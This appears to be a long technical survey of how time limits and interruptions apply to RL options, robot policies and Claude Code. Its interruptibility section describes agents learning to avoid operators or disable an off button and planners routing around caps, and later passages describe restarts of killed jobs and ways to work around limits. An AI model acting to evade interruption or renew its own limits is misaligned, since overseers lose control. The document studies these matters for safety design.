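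Mann and colleagues tested this in a simulated city where the options are bus routes and the places they end are bus stops. The planner added many stops when there was no penalty. A constant penalty of 0.05 reduced the number, and the planner still found the best route for the journey they tested. In a second task, the agent managed a warehouse with two options, one that restocked it and one that ordered nothing. Both options initially ran forever, and the planner learned when to end them. Larger penalties produced longer options and faster planning, but worse decisions about stock.

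These remedies save computation by making options longer, while a safety cap makes them shorter. If a development team uses both, its training method may favor the long commitments that its safety staff want to break up. Longer options do help oversight in one way, since Harb and colleagues point out that they make behavior easier to interpret. A person can follow "go to the next intersection" more easily than a stream of joystick movements.

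### Model error and the best time to stop

A planner chooses an option by predicting where it will lead, and small errors in the prediction build up as the option runs. *The cost of commitment in option-based hierarchical RL*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, introduces a "commitment loss" that weighs deliberation cost against this growing error.

The paper considers two sources of error. In one, the agent has learned its model from limited data, so its predictions are slightly wrong. In the other, something outside the agent keeps changing, and the agent observes it only between options. A delivery robot would have this problem if it checked the traffic before each trip but not during it. For both, the paper derives how likely the agent should be to stop, given the deliberation cost and the size of the error.

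A simplified calculation shows why a best length exists. Suppose every option lasts L steps, each new choice costs η, and prediction errors cost cL per step because they grow with the length of the option. The total cost per step is

η/L + cL,

which is lowest when L = √(η/c). If η = 1 and c = 0.01, the best length is ten steps. It falls to five if choosing becomes four times cheaper, and also if errors become four times as costly.

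*When to Re-Commit* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies the same balance in systems that reason about images and text. It uses the term "commitment depth" for the number of actions between one round of planning and the next. The next section describes robot experiments that measured the effects of changing this number.

Model error gives even designers who care only about performance a reason to limit an option's length, so their interests partly coincide with an overseer's. Their interests diverge over harm that the reward function leaves out. If a robot loses no reward for scratching the floor, c does not include the scratches, and the calculated length will be best for the robot's reward but too long for the floor's owner.

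### Learning from being stopped

An agent that keeps learning can also learn from its interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing for the trip. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although its owner considers the outdoor work more important. It might also learn to disable its off button.

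Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy. A rule determines when to interrupt, for example when an operator sends a signal or a robot nears a cliff. A substitute policy then chooses the actions, such as stopping or stepping back. The interruption takes effect only with probability θ, so that the agent can still explore the situations where people tend to interrupt it.

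An agent is safely interruptible if, for every such rule and substitute policy, there is some way to raise θ toward 1 while the agent still learns the policy that would be best for the task if there were no interruptions. It eventually acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. This requirement is much more demanding than interruptibility alone. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that overriding an agent's actions makes any policy interruptible. Keeping the overrides from distorting what the agent learns is harder.

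Whether an agent qualifies depends on how it updates its values. Q-learning, a common algorithm, moves its estimate of an action's value toward

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum covers all the actions a′ available there. An algorithm called Sarsa uses r + γQ(s′, a′) instead, where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next. If an operator forces a worthless action in s′, Sarsa lowers its estimate of the action that led there. Q-learning still uses the best action in s′, so the interruption does not count against the earlier choice.

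Orseau and Armstrong show the consequence in an environment with two states. The agent can stay in the first state and earn a reward of 0.9 per step. It can also move to the second and earn 1 per step, but there an operator may force it to take an action that earns nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, staying is worth 1.8, and moving is worth 2 if nobody interferes. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa learns to stay where the operator can't interrupt it, while Q-learning learns to move. Sarsa avoids this problem with a small change to its update, which uses an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

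These proofs come with strong conditions. They assume a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can't make an irreversible mistake. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often. To allow this, one of the schedules that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient is

θ = 1 − c′/log t,

where t is the number of steps so far and c′ is a constant between 0 and 1. With c′ = 1, the agent would still ignore the stop signal about 7% of the time after a million steps. That may be tolerable in a simulator, but not on a factory floor. Whether θ can rise faster without losing the guarantee is an open question in their paper.

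They also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealized agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist interruption.

Many current agents rely on policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behavior directly and are commonly used to train language models by reinforcement learning. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists these methods and Sarsa among those that are not safely interruptible without changes. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether all algorithms of this kind can easily be made safely interruptible.

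### Cutting whole options short

Orseau and Armstrong prove their results for individual actions. They remark that their framework resembles options, but they do not analyze what an agent learns when someone interrupts an option before it finishes.

An older theorem by Sutton and colleagues answers part of the question for intra-option Q-learning, a method that updates values after every step instead of waiting for an option to end. After each action, the method updates every option that would have taken the same action. To estimate what follows, it uses the option's own chance of stopping in the next state, whether or not the option actually stopped there. They proved that the estimates converge to the correct option values whatever options the agent executes during learning. An overseer can therefore cut options short without distorting these values, if the agent still tries every action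 in every state infinitely often.

Methods that update only when an option ends are more vulnerable. They calculate the option's value from the state where it stopped, whether it ended on its own or an overseer interrupted it. If the agent can restart the option from that state, the estimate still includes the benefit of finishing. Otherwise, the agent learns that the option tends to leave it in a state where it can't continue, and comes to avoid the option.

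The theorem applies only to Markov options whose policies always choose the same action in the same state. A built-in timeout makes an option semi-Markov, and Sutton and colleagues write that such an option generally has to finish before the agent can evaluate it. If a separate program keeps the time and interrupts a Markov option, the option remains Markov and the theorem still applies. This is another reason, besides the risk of tampering, to keep the clock outside the agent.

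Correct values do not determine how an agent will respond to a limit it can foresee. Orseau and Armstrong show that a policy that maximizes the reward it will actually receive, interruptions included, is not safely interruptible in general. In the two-state example, such an agent stays in the first state. A planner with an accurate model of its caps will likewise plan around the places where a cap would strand it, and it may choose to disable the timer if it has an action that does so.

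An agent that ignores the cap causes a different problem. Suppose a kitchen robot must stop after ten minutes, and it picks up a pan of hot oil with ten seconds left. If it acts as though no interruption will come, it has no reason to put the pan down first. Orseau and Armstrong note this problem with scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown at two o'clock every morning. They want the agent to prepare for the shutdown without resisting it, and say that this may require a completely different solution. A duration cap is a scheduled interruption, so their guarantee doesn't ensure that the agent will prepare for it.

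*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "interruptibility" more broadly to mean that people must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent must be unable to tamper with the controls. It recommends that developers build these controls outside the agent's reasoning loop and include milder measures, such as slowing or pausing the agent, to use before full termination. Stop commands in real software often don't meet this standard, as a later section describes. The document also makes whoever controls the agent's execution environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary.

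## How long robot and driving policies act before looking again

Engineers who run learned policies on robots always choose a duration cap, though they call it something else. Most of these policies learn by imitating recordings of people steering a robot through a task. The policy receives the latest camera images and predicts a sequence of motor commands, called an action chunk. The robot executes the first part of the chunk without using new images and discards the rest. The policy then predicts a new chunk from fresh images.

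The execution horizon is the number of commands the policy executes before looking again. Each chunk is a macro-action, and the execution horizon sets its maximum length. The limit is easy to specify, since eight commands at ten per second take 0.8 seconds. It is also easy to enforce, because the control software drops any commands beyond the horizon, whatever the policy predicted. To measure how much the limit reduces performance, researchers can run the same trained policy at several horizons and count successes.

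However, each new chunk starts automatically. In one task from *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a robot has two minutes to slide a slip of paper into a small plastic bag. At ten commands per second, executing two commands per chunk, it can run 600 chunks, and no person reviews any of them. The cap limits how out of date the robot's information can get, but the robot can keep trying for as long as the task lasts.

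### Success rates at different horizons

In *VLA Knows Its Limits*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands, on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a single robot arm. One version of the model predicted 10 commands at a time and another predicted 50. On the LIBERO-10 tasks, the first version's success rate rose from 76.0% when it carried out two commands before looking again to 90.4% when it carried out all ten. The second version's success rate was 91.2% at ten commands, peaked at 91.9% at fifteen, and fell to 68.6% at fifty.

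They also ran the 50-command version on a real arm, with ten trials per setting and partial credit for each stage completed. On the task of putting a Rubik's cube into a bowl, the arm scored 76.0 out of 100 at a horizon of five, 97.5 at ten and 56.5 at forty. Results on another task were erratic, as one would expect from so few trials, and the types of failure are more informative. At horizons of five or less, the arm hesitated or stalled, because the first few commands in a chunk tend to produce very small movements. Between twenty and forty, it often reached too far or hit the work surface, and above forty it frequently dropped objects.

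In *PACE*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison with π0.5 on 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, with 900 attempts per task for each method. The robots execute 50 commands per second. The last column gives the success rates of their own method, which chooses a new horizon for each chunk.

| Task | 5 commands (0.1 s) | 25 commands (0.5 s) | 50 commands (1 s) | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
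| Average of all 50 | 48.8% | 57.8% | 53.4% | 64.2% |
| Click a bell | 97.8% | 49.2% | 41.4% | 91.4% |
| Put bottles in a dustbin | 0.3% | 79.3% | 70.8% | 88.9% |
| Open a microwave | 33.3% | 26.0% | 60.3% | 45.0% |

A cap of 0.1 seconds is nearly ideal for the bell task but makes the bottle task impossible. If an overseer set one cap for every task, performance on some of them would be much worse.

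### Why success peaks in the middle

Wang and colleagues explain the peak by two errors that change in opposite directions. One is drift within a chunk. Every command depends on the same images, so later commands become less suitable as the scene changes. When they looked inside the model, they found that late commands drew on the same parts of the image and instruction as early ones, with nearly the same weights.

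The other error is inconsistency between chunks. A robot may start to approach a cup from the left, look again, and predict an approach from the right. Either approach would work, but the robot may fail if it switches between them.

Suppose a task takes L commands and the robot executes e commands from each chunk. There are L/e chunks and L/e − 1 joins between them. Let each join cost δ, and let the drift in each chunk cost k·e·ln e, which grows somewhat faster than the chunk's length. The total error is

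E(e) = (L/e − 1)δ + (L/e)·k·e·ln e = (L/e − 1)δ + Lk ln e.

Its slope is

dE/de = (L/e²)(ke − δ).

The slope is negative when e is below δ/k and positive above it, so lengthening the chunks reduces the error only up to that point. The best horizon is therefore e* = δ/k. With L = 100, δ = 10 and k = 1, the total error is 990 at a horizon of one, 351 at five, 320 at ten, 340 at twenty and 401 at fifty.

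If δ/k is greater than the number of commands the policy predicts, the robot should execute the whole chunk. This is consistent with the 10-command version of π0.5, which did best on LIBERO-10 when it executed all 10 commands. The calculation resembles the one for deliberation cost in the previous section, but here choosing again makes the result worse even if computing takes no time or resources.

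The drift formula is an assumption, and Wang and colleagues say their proof shows only that a best horizon exists. They also assume that every join is equally harmful, but Nie and colleagues' results cast doubt on this. When Nie and colleagues tried every horizon from 1 to 50 on the bell task, the success rate peaked near six, fell by almost 40 percentage points around 25, and peaked again near 35, whereas the formula allows only one peak. This is probably because the harm from a join depends on what the robot is doing at the time.

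PACE relies on the tendency of robots that imitate people to slow down just before they grasp, release or align something. The software calculates the speed of the predicted motion, and the robot executes the chunk of commands up to the first pronounced dip in speed before looking again. In one successful attempt at stacking real bowls, the robot executed around 30 commands between looks while the arm approached and carried a bowl, 7 during alignment, and 43 afterwards.

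When a policy looks matters as well as how often. Nie and colleagues tested PACE on six tasks against fixed horizons that matched its average length, and PACE did better on all six, by 1.6 to 10.6 percentage points. On a real arm placing objects on a plate, PACE succeeded 88% of the time and a fixed horizon of five 87%, but PACE used about 85% fewer predictions per successful attempt.

These methods search for the horizon that completes the most tasks, which may not be the safest one. *Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to learn the horizon, with task success as the only reward. PACE executes up to the full chunk when it finds no clear dip, so the robot acts longest without looking when the software has no signal about when to stop. A safety engineer would probably make the robot look again sooner in that case.

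Looking more often also does little good if the policy is wrong. In one failed attempt, a robot had to open a pencil case before inserting a pen. With the case only partly open, PACE shortened the horizon to six or seven commands, but each new prediction still moved the pen towards the case. A check-in with the policy that made the mistake is much weaker than one with a person or an independent program.

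### When shorter horizons become better

Zeng and colleagues attribute the inconsistency between chunks largely to a lack of memory. Most of these policies take only the last one or two camera frames as input, while the people they imitate remember what they have been doing. If a demonstrator pauses for ten steps before moving on, every frame of the pause looks the same, so a policy that predicts again partway through can't distinguish the first step from the ninth and may wait until time runs out. The robot turning the knob of a locked door in the previous section had the same problem. A chunk that covers the whole pause avoids the problem.

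Zeng and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks, which were attaching a table leg, pushing a T-shaped block, inserting a gear, and doing kitchen chores. The policies saw two frames and executed between 1 and 15 commands before looking again. When the policies learned from human demonstrations, success rose and then fell on all four tasks as this horizon grew. The researchers then replaced the human demonstrations with ones from programs whose actions depended only on information the policy also received. Success was then highest at a horizon of one command and fell almost steadily as the horizon grew. When they added pauses, hidden plans and repeated alignments to the table-leg program, success again peaked at an intermediate horizon.

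An older explanation is that errors compound. A small mistake puts the robot in an unfamiliar position, where it makes a larger one. A robot that predicts less often has fewer chances to go wrong. Zeng and colleagues found some support for this when data was scarce. With only 100 demonstrations from the memoryless program, the best horizon for the table leg was four. With 200 or more, extra data changed the curve only slightly, as did three rounds of training on corrections. They ran these tests only on the table leg.

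Giving the policy more memory made long horizons unnecessary. On the table leg, the best horizon was six with two frames of memory, and one or two with 16 or 20 frames. Two tasks on real robots showed the same change, at ten commands per second:

| Task and memory | 0.2 s horizon | 0.4 s horizon | 0.8 s horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispense one pill, 2 frames | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Dispense one pill, 8 frames | 90% | 80% | 60% |
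| Paper into bag, 2 frames | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Paper into bag, 8 frames | 85% | 70% | 55% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the difference between 75% and 90% is three pills. The reversal on both tasks is better evidence than any single comparison. More memory did not always help. At the shortest horizon, policies with 12 frames did worse than those with 8, and longer memories generally need more training data. Still, on these tasks a tight cap did not lower the success rate once the policy had about a second of memory. Tests of a cap on a policy with little memory will therefore overestimate the harm to a policy with a better one.

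Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, also conclude that chunking helps partly because it imitates how people's actions depend on the past. They tested "delayed" policies, which choose a single command at every step but base it on an image from several steps earlier. Across 90 simulated tasks, these did as well as action chunking or better. In other settings, the delay alone was not enough. There, chunking also helped by training the policy to predict from images of many different ages, which makes it more robust, much as combining several policies would.

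The delayed policies make a new choice at every step, so they satisfy even the strictest cap on execution horizon, but they may react ten steps late. If the cap is meant to make a robot react in time to a person who walks in front of it, engineers should limit the age of the image used to choose each command.

### One lane change

A robot that detects danger also needs a safe way to respond. In *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*, De Cooman and Suykens (2025) study this problem with a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The car's options include changing speed, changing lanes, continuing as before and emergency braking. The agent learns which option to choose, but fixed rules determine when each one is available. The software blocks an option from starting if it predicts that the option will become unsafe. It repeats this check at every time step and ends the option if it no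 longer passes. Unlike the interruption rule in the previous section, this check does not depend on the agent's reward.

The prediction uses a braking rule. Let Δx be the gap between two cars, v_L the speed of the one in front, v_F the speed of the one behind, and b the strongest braking that either can manage. The state is safe if

min(Δx, Δx + v_L²/2b − v_F²/2b) > Δx_safe.

The gap between the two cars must exceed a minimum both now and after both have braked to a standstill. In an invented example, b = 5 m/s² and the minimum gap is 10 meters. Moving left would put the agent's car, which is traveling at 30 m/s, 20 meters behind a car going the same speed.

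1. The software checks that the agent's car is traveling at 3 m/s or more and is at least 5 centimeters from the center of the left lane. It then imagines the car already in that lane, with all other traffic unchanged, and applies the braking rule along the way. Both cars would need 90 meters to stop, so the gap would remain 20 meters, and the lane change may begin.
2. The car steers left. The complete move takes about five seconds at top speed, and the software repeats the check at every step with the latest positions and speeds.
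3. Two seconds in, the car in front slows to 28 m/s. It would now stop within 78 meters, and the rule predicts a final gap of about 8 meters. The option ends.
4. The agent's car is now partway between lanes. The agent can choose the option that steers back to the center of the old lane, if the check allows it. The emergency option is always available. It brakes as hard as the safety limits permit, tries to hold the car's sideways position, and lasts one time step, so the agent can choose again immediately.

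If nothing goes wrong, the lane change ends when the car is within 5 centimeters of the new lane's center. It also ends if the speed drops below 3 m/s, because otherwise a nearly stopped car could stay partway through the change indefinitely.

None of the trained policies crashed during training or evaluation. One policy had no options and set its speed and position directly, but the same braking rule limited its choices, so the rule explains the lack of crashes. The options made lane changes more consistent, at about five seconds each, while the policy without them often changed lanes abruptly. The simulated traffic was easier to predict than real traffic because the other cars followed fixed rules. The prediction ignores how other cars might respond to a lane change, so a human driver who speeds up to close the gap would be a harder test.

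### Stopping partway

A simple two-second cap would end every one of these lane changes with the car between lanes, when finishing would often be safer. Acceptable stopping states depend on the skill. A car changing lanes needs to be in the center of one lane or the other, while an arm carrying a glass can stop almost anywhere if it keeps its grip. For a physical skill, the designer must therefore specify not only a time limit but also where the skill may stop and how the robot gets there from any point along the way.

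Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues build this into a robot's control software in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025). Before the robot makes the next small part of a movement, the software adds a braking motion that ends in a state where the robot can safely remain. It checks the whole sequence against every position that nearby people could reach in that time. If the sequence passes, the robot makes that part of the movement. Otherwise, it performs the braking motion from the last sequence that passed. A robot that starts in a safe state therefore always has a verified way to stop. The software can repeat the check 1,000 times per second, far more often than the policy predicts a new chunk.

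The guarantee depends on limits on how fast people move, how wrong the sensors are, and how far the robot strays from its planned path. It also depends on what counts as safe. When the robot sorts blocks beside a person, it must be completely still before any contact is possible. When it feeds someone, it may touch them as long as its kinetic energy stays below a threshold for pain and injury. This condition allows the robot to stop with a fork in the person's mouth, although they would presumably want it removed.

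Robots completed tasks far more often when they braked along their intended path than when they steered away from danger. In three simulated tasks with a moving obstacle, the braking method succeeded 69% to 72% of the time, depending on whether it allowed gentle contact. A standard method that pushes the robot off its path succeeded 4% of the time. According to Römer and colleagues, such detours take the robot into situations its training never covered. An ordinary controller with no protection succeeded 91% of the time, but their own system reached only 70% with its safety filter off, so the braking itself seems to have little effect on the success rate.

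A stop can also disrupt the policy when it resumes. Römer and colleagues therefore give the policy camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so that a stationary robot looks like one in the middle of a movement. This may conflict with Zeng and colleagues' remedy, because a policy with a memory of the last second can detect that the robot has been standing still, and may respond badly unless its training included such stops. The memory that makes short horizons practical could therefore make safety stops harder to recover from, but neither study tested the combination.

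### What verification says about termination

Römer and colleagues prove that the robot can always stop safely, but not that a skill will ever finish. In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a dissertation on verifiable robots, Quartey (2026) treats skills much like options but acknowledges that learned policies give only weak guarantees about what will happen. The dissertation introduces a kind of skill that predicts its effects, such as "the robot is holding the book", along with its movements. Software can compare the expected effects with the robot's progress and make a new plan if something has gone wrong.

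This helps a supervisor detect a skill that is making no progress, but it does not prove that the skill will end. Quartey claims that people can assess a robot's behavior under the assumptions of its models. The same learned model also produces both the predicted effects and the movements, so one error could affect both.

For now, a clock outside the policy is the firm guarantee that an attempt will end. In Zeng and colleagues' simulations, some robots hovered over the table leg and repeatedly realigned themselves without picking it up. Each chunk ended on time, but the attempt continued until the simulator stopped it at about 120% of the length of the longest demonstration. A simulator can then reset the scene, but on a real robot the clock would have to trigger a stopping motion that someone had already checked for that skill.

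## Time limits on commands and recurring tasks in Claude Code

Time limits should be simplest for software agents, because a computer can end a running program far more easily than a robot can put down a pan of hot oil. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, is a useful test because Anthropic publishes the agent's time limits and dates many of the changes to them. A developer describes a task, and an AI model called Claude reads and edits files and issues commands, such as one to run a test suite. The program around the model executes and times those commands.

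The table lists the main limits that Anthropic documented as of November 2026.

| | Default | Maximum | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command that Claude waits for | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | Usually moves to the background |
| Background command, unattended session | 30 minutes | 2 hours | Stops, and Claude may restart it |
| Background command, local session | None | None | Runs until it finishes or something stops it |
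| Watch on a log file or data feed | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | Ends, and Claude may restart it |
| Recurring task | 7 days | 7 days | Runs once more, then deletes itself |
| Multiple-choice question to the user | None | 10 minutes, if the user sets a limit | Closes, and Claude decides |

### A limit on waiting

Claude normally runs a command in the foreground and waits for the result. The default time limit is two minutes, and Claude can ask for up to ten. If the command is still running when the time is up, Claude Code moves it to the background. Claude gets a notice with a task number and the name of the file collecting the output, and can work on something else while the command continues.

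The time limit restricts how long the agent waits, but not how long the process runs. This is useful because a frozen program can't hold up the whole task, and Claude can choose again within ten minutes. But a command that is copying files to an outside server will keep copying them in the third minute just as it did in the first. The robots in the previous section discarded any movements beyond their execution horizon, whereas Claude Code lets the macro-action continue and only monitors it less closely.

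There are two exceptions. Claude Code stops a command at its time limit if the command begins with "sleep", an instruction to do nothing for a set time. An operator can also turn off the move to the background, so that every foreground command stops at its limit. That setting creates the kind of duration cap people in this field usually mean, but it is not the default.

Anthropic gives convenience and cost as its reasons for moving commands to the background. According to Anthropic's release notes (2026), Claude Code has moved calls to outside tools to the background after two minutes since July 17, 2026, so that the session stays usable. Since November 4, it has done the same after three minutes, on every cloud provider, with commands started by background subagents (separate instances of Claude that work on part of a task and report back). This is because Claude Code keeps a stored copy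 of the conversation that makes the next request cheaper, and a long wait would let this copy expire.

According to an April 15 entry in Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), the tool for running commands now enforces the documented ten-minute maximum. It previously accepted arbitrarily large values, so Claude could in effect choose its own limit.

### How the background limit came and went

Claude can also start a command in the background from the beginning. Anthropic suggests this for development servers, which let a programmer try out a website while working on it, and for other processes meant to run for a long time. The limit on these commands changed three times within a month, as the release notes from Anthropic show:

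- On September 3, 2026, Anthropic removed a one-hour limit on background commands started by subagents. They could then run until they finished or something stopped them, like those of the main session.
- On September 29, it introduced a limit for all background commands, with a default of 30 minutes and a maximum of two hours.
- On October 2, it restricted that limit to unattended sessions, such as automated test runs and sessions in the cloud. Sessions in a terminal, the desktop app or a code editor went back to having none.

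The notes give no reason for the last change. One likely explanation is that a programmer who works with a development server all day does not want it to stop after two hours, and can stop it by hand. In an unattended session, a server might keep running without anyone noticing.

The distinction is sensible, but it depends on how the session started, not on whether anyone is watching. A terminal that a developer leaves open overnight has no limit, while a cloud session has one even if its owner is following every step on a phone.

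In unattended sessions, a command can run for 30 minutes by default after it enters the background, even if Claude first ran it in the foreground. The default is ten minutes when a user starts Claude Code with a single text prompt and no further conversation. At the limit, Claude Code stops the command and gives Claude the reason. Claude can then restart the command with a longer limit if the work still needs it.

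Claude decides whether to renew a process, so the two-hour maximum applies only to each attempt. The stop notice helps with a process that Claude has forgotten, but not with one that Claude would renew.

Operators can use two settings to raise the background limits, but they can't lower them. Anthropic notes that a smaller value leaves the standard limits in place, so a company couldn't use these settings to stop unattended background commands after five minutes.

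Claude Code can also end commands for reasons other than a time limit. It stops a command when the subagent that started it finishes, if the main conversation was waiting for that subagent. It also kills any command whose output exceeds 5 gigabytes, and on Linux an operator can cap the memory that commands use. A faulty program can fill a disk within minutes, so a limit on output may help long before a two-hour time limit does.

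### Tasks that repeat

A user can ask Claude to repeat a prompt at intervals, for example to check every ten minutes whether a new version of a website is working. The task runs only while the session is open and Claude is idle. It runs one last time seven days after it was created, then deletes itself. Anthropic says this expiry limits how long a forgotten task can run.

In March 2026, the blogger the-gigi's *Claude Code Deep Dive* reproduced a session in which Claude set up a task and noted that it would expire after three days. Anthropic has since more than doubled that limit.

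An expiry date limits how long a task exists, but not how much it does. Over seven days, a daily task runs about seven times, while a task that runs every minute can run 10,080 times. If a mistake in the prompt causes the task to delete the wrong files, that can happen on the first run, long before the task expires.

In March, closing the terminal was a second limit on scheduled tasks. The-gigi wrote that it ended all of them, which kept forgotten ones from running indefinitely. Since April 15, Claude Code has restored unexpired tasks when the user resumes the session, according to Anthropic's changelog. It doesn't make up missed runs or restart background commands that were running when the session ended.

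For tasks needed longer than a week, Anthropic recommends either cancelling and recreating them before they expire or using a more durable kind of task. Durable options include cloud tasks, which run without the user's computer, and the desktop app's scheduler. The seven-day limit therefore covers temporary loops. People who choose a durable schedule have decided that they want something lasting, though they can forget it just as easily.

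Anthropic has also made the durable tasks less likely to stop by accident. A cloud task used to turn itself off the first time its owner's connection to GitHub, a code-hosting service, was missing. Since September 17, 2026, according to Anthropic, it has skipped the run and retried for up to 72 hours. This improves reliability but removes one way a neglected task used to end.

If the user doesn't specify an interval for a loop, Claude chooses one after each run, between one minute and one hour. When Claude finished a run without scheduling the next or ending the loop, Claude Code used to schedule one more run itself. Since November 6, the loop has ended instead, so each further run now depends on a new decision by Claude. A later section discusses general rules against loops that arrange their own continuation, as these do.

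Claude Code's usage report is a simpler safeguard than an expiry date. Since August 25, it has shown how often each loop has run and how much text the model has processed for it, so users can spot a runaway loop. This helps only users who look at the report.

### Counting turns and waiting for answers

A user who defines a subagent can cap its number of turns. A turn is one round in which the model responds and uses its tools. Like Osogami's proposed limit on consecutive actions, this cap restricts the number of choices, not the time they take. A subagent that takes 20 turns and waits ten minutes for a command in each will run for more than three hours. If a background subagent starts a build in its last turn, the build will keep running after the subagent has finished.

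Claude Code also limits how long a subagent can stall in the middle of a response. According to Anthropic, since April 17, 2026, a stalled subagent fails with an error after ten minutes instead of hanging. This catches broken connections without ending subagents that are making slow progress.

Claude can also stop to ask the user a multiple-choice question. Until July 3, unanswered questions closed by default and Claude continued without an answer. Now a question stays open unless the user has chosen a limit of one, five or ten minutes. When the limit expires, Claude Code submits whatever the user had already selected and tells Claude that the user may be away. Claude then proceeds on its own judgment and can ask again later.

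With that setting, a check-in no longer guarantees that a person decides, because Claude goes ahead if nobody answers. Claude Code does the opposite for some dangerous deletions. Certain modes let Claude run most commands without asking, but a command that could delete important files still triggers a prompt. On September 23, Anthropic changed this prompt to wait two minutes for an answer, then refuse the command and give Claude a hint about rewriting it. Both timeouts let a session continue while the user is away, but only the second blocks the action that was awaiting approval.

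The question timer also uses the terminal window as a sign of whether anyone is there. According to Anthropic, the timer doesn't count down while the terminal reports that its window is in front. A developer who goes home with the window in front may therefore find the question still open in the morning, even with a one-minute limit.

A few limits require a person to renew them. A user can give Claude a goal to pursue over many turns, and if the goal depends on a long background job, Claude checks on the job from time to time. The first check comes after 30 minutes, the second an hour later, and each one after that two hours later. Since August 25, Anthropic has limited idle sessions to three of these checks per goal, with three more allowed when the user next sends a message. Claude therefore makes its third check after about three and a half hours and then has to wait for the user. This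 small limit doesn't stop the background job, but Claude can't extend it by deciding that the work is worthwhile.

### One overnight build

Suppose a developer asks Claude at 10 p.m. to build a large program, which takes three hours. Claude starts the build in the foreground with the default limit. At 10:02, Claude Code moves it to the background.

On the developer's own computer, no further time limit applies, and the build finishes at 1 a.m. In a cloud session, it goes differently:

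1. The 30-minute limit starts at 10:02 and ends the build at 10:32.
2. Claude restarts it in the background with the two-hour maximum, and it stops again at 12:32.
3. Claude restarts it once more. If the build software has kept the parts it completed, only 28 minutes of work remain, and the build finishes at about 1 a.m.
4. If the software starts from scratch each time, the build never finishes, like the interrupted upload described earlier. If Claude keeps trying, it will be on its sixth attempt by 7 a.m.

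The operator could have avoided the last outcome by raising the maximum to four hours, but Claude would still have had to request that much time for the build. The same setting also raises the maximum for foreground commands, so Claude could wait up to four hours for a command that has frozen.

The developer also wants to follow the build's progress. If Claude sets up a check every half hour and no one cancels it, the check can run 336 times in a week, almost always after the build has finished. Claude could watch the log file instead. A watch lasts 30 minutes at most, so a three-hour build needs at least six in a row. Before September 14, 2026, Claude could start a watch with no deadline.

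At 11:30, Claude finds that one component doesn't compile and asks whether to repair it or leave it out. With the default settings on the developer's computer, Claude waits until morning for an answer. If the developer has set a five-minute limit and the terminal isn't in front, Claude decides itself at 11:35.

The last step of the build publishes the finished program on a public server. This takes a few seconds, so none of the time limits is likely to prevent it. If a limit ends the build just after that step, the program will stay published, a problem the next section covers. A developer who is worried about publication should require approval for the publishing command.

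### Killed jobs

Time limits are disruptive when a job ends and its owner doesn't know why. In *Claude Code Background Task Dies at 30 Minutes?*, Mercer describes a problem that a Claude Code user on a Mac reported on August 8, 2026. The user had recorded two termination signals exactly 1,800 seconds apart, each sent to a background command. Anthropic's documentation at the time did not list a 30-minute limit.

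This doesn't prove that Claude Code had a hidden timer. Some of the user's tasks ran past 30 minutes normally, and Mercer stresses that nobody had confirmed what sent the signals. Mercer also writes for a company that sells tools for AI agents, and the article ends by promoting them. Still, an unexplained stop can take a lot of work to diagnose. Mercer recommends recording the times, ruling out four other causes and running a harmless test program before blaming Claude Code. The limit added in September avoids much of this work because Claude gets a notice with the cause.

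If a job must survive, Mercer suggests starting it outside Claude Code, under a separate program that keeps it running, and asking Claude only to read its logs. This is good practical advice, but Claude Code's limits then no longer apply to the job. A cap so tight that people routinely work around it ends up controlling only the short jobs.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has had similar complaints. In the forum post *Background command format and behavior is changing without notice*, a user reported that foreground commands had begun to time out after ten minutes, so the user's team switched to background commands. A day later the timeouts disappeared, but the format of the background output changed, which broke a system the team had built to make the agent continue after a long command. Two days after that, the ten-minute timeouts returned. This is one user's account, not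 Cursor's documentation, but it suggests that a limit that keeps changing can cause more trouble than a strict one that stays the same.

Anthropic's reversals are better evidence that some limits got in the way. On July 17, Anthropic capped each session at 200 subagents and 200 web searches to stop runaway loops. Three weeks later it removed the subagent cap, noting that long sessions would no longer be blocked from starting new subagents, but it kept the limits on how many could run at once. On October 5, it replaced the fixed number of searches in interactive sessions with a budget that refills by 100 an hour, which slows a runaway loop but doesn't end it.

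Anthropic also tightened some limits by making deadlines for watches compulsory and letting unscheduled loops expire. Overall, it mostly loosened the limits that cut off work and tightened those on waiting and watching. One would expect this of a company trying to keep its product useful. As a result, the remaining limits do little to restrain an agent that is actively doing the wrong thing.

### How long useful tasks run

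Whether a two-hour cap is strict depends on how long agents need to run. This differs from how long a task would take a skilled person, which people often use to describe an agent's abilities. Claude might spend 20 minutes on a repair that would take a programmer a day, and no limit in the table would end it early. But a three-hour test suite would exceed the two-hour cap no matter who started it. The caps on commands therefore affect slow computations more than difficult problems.

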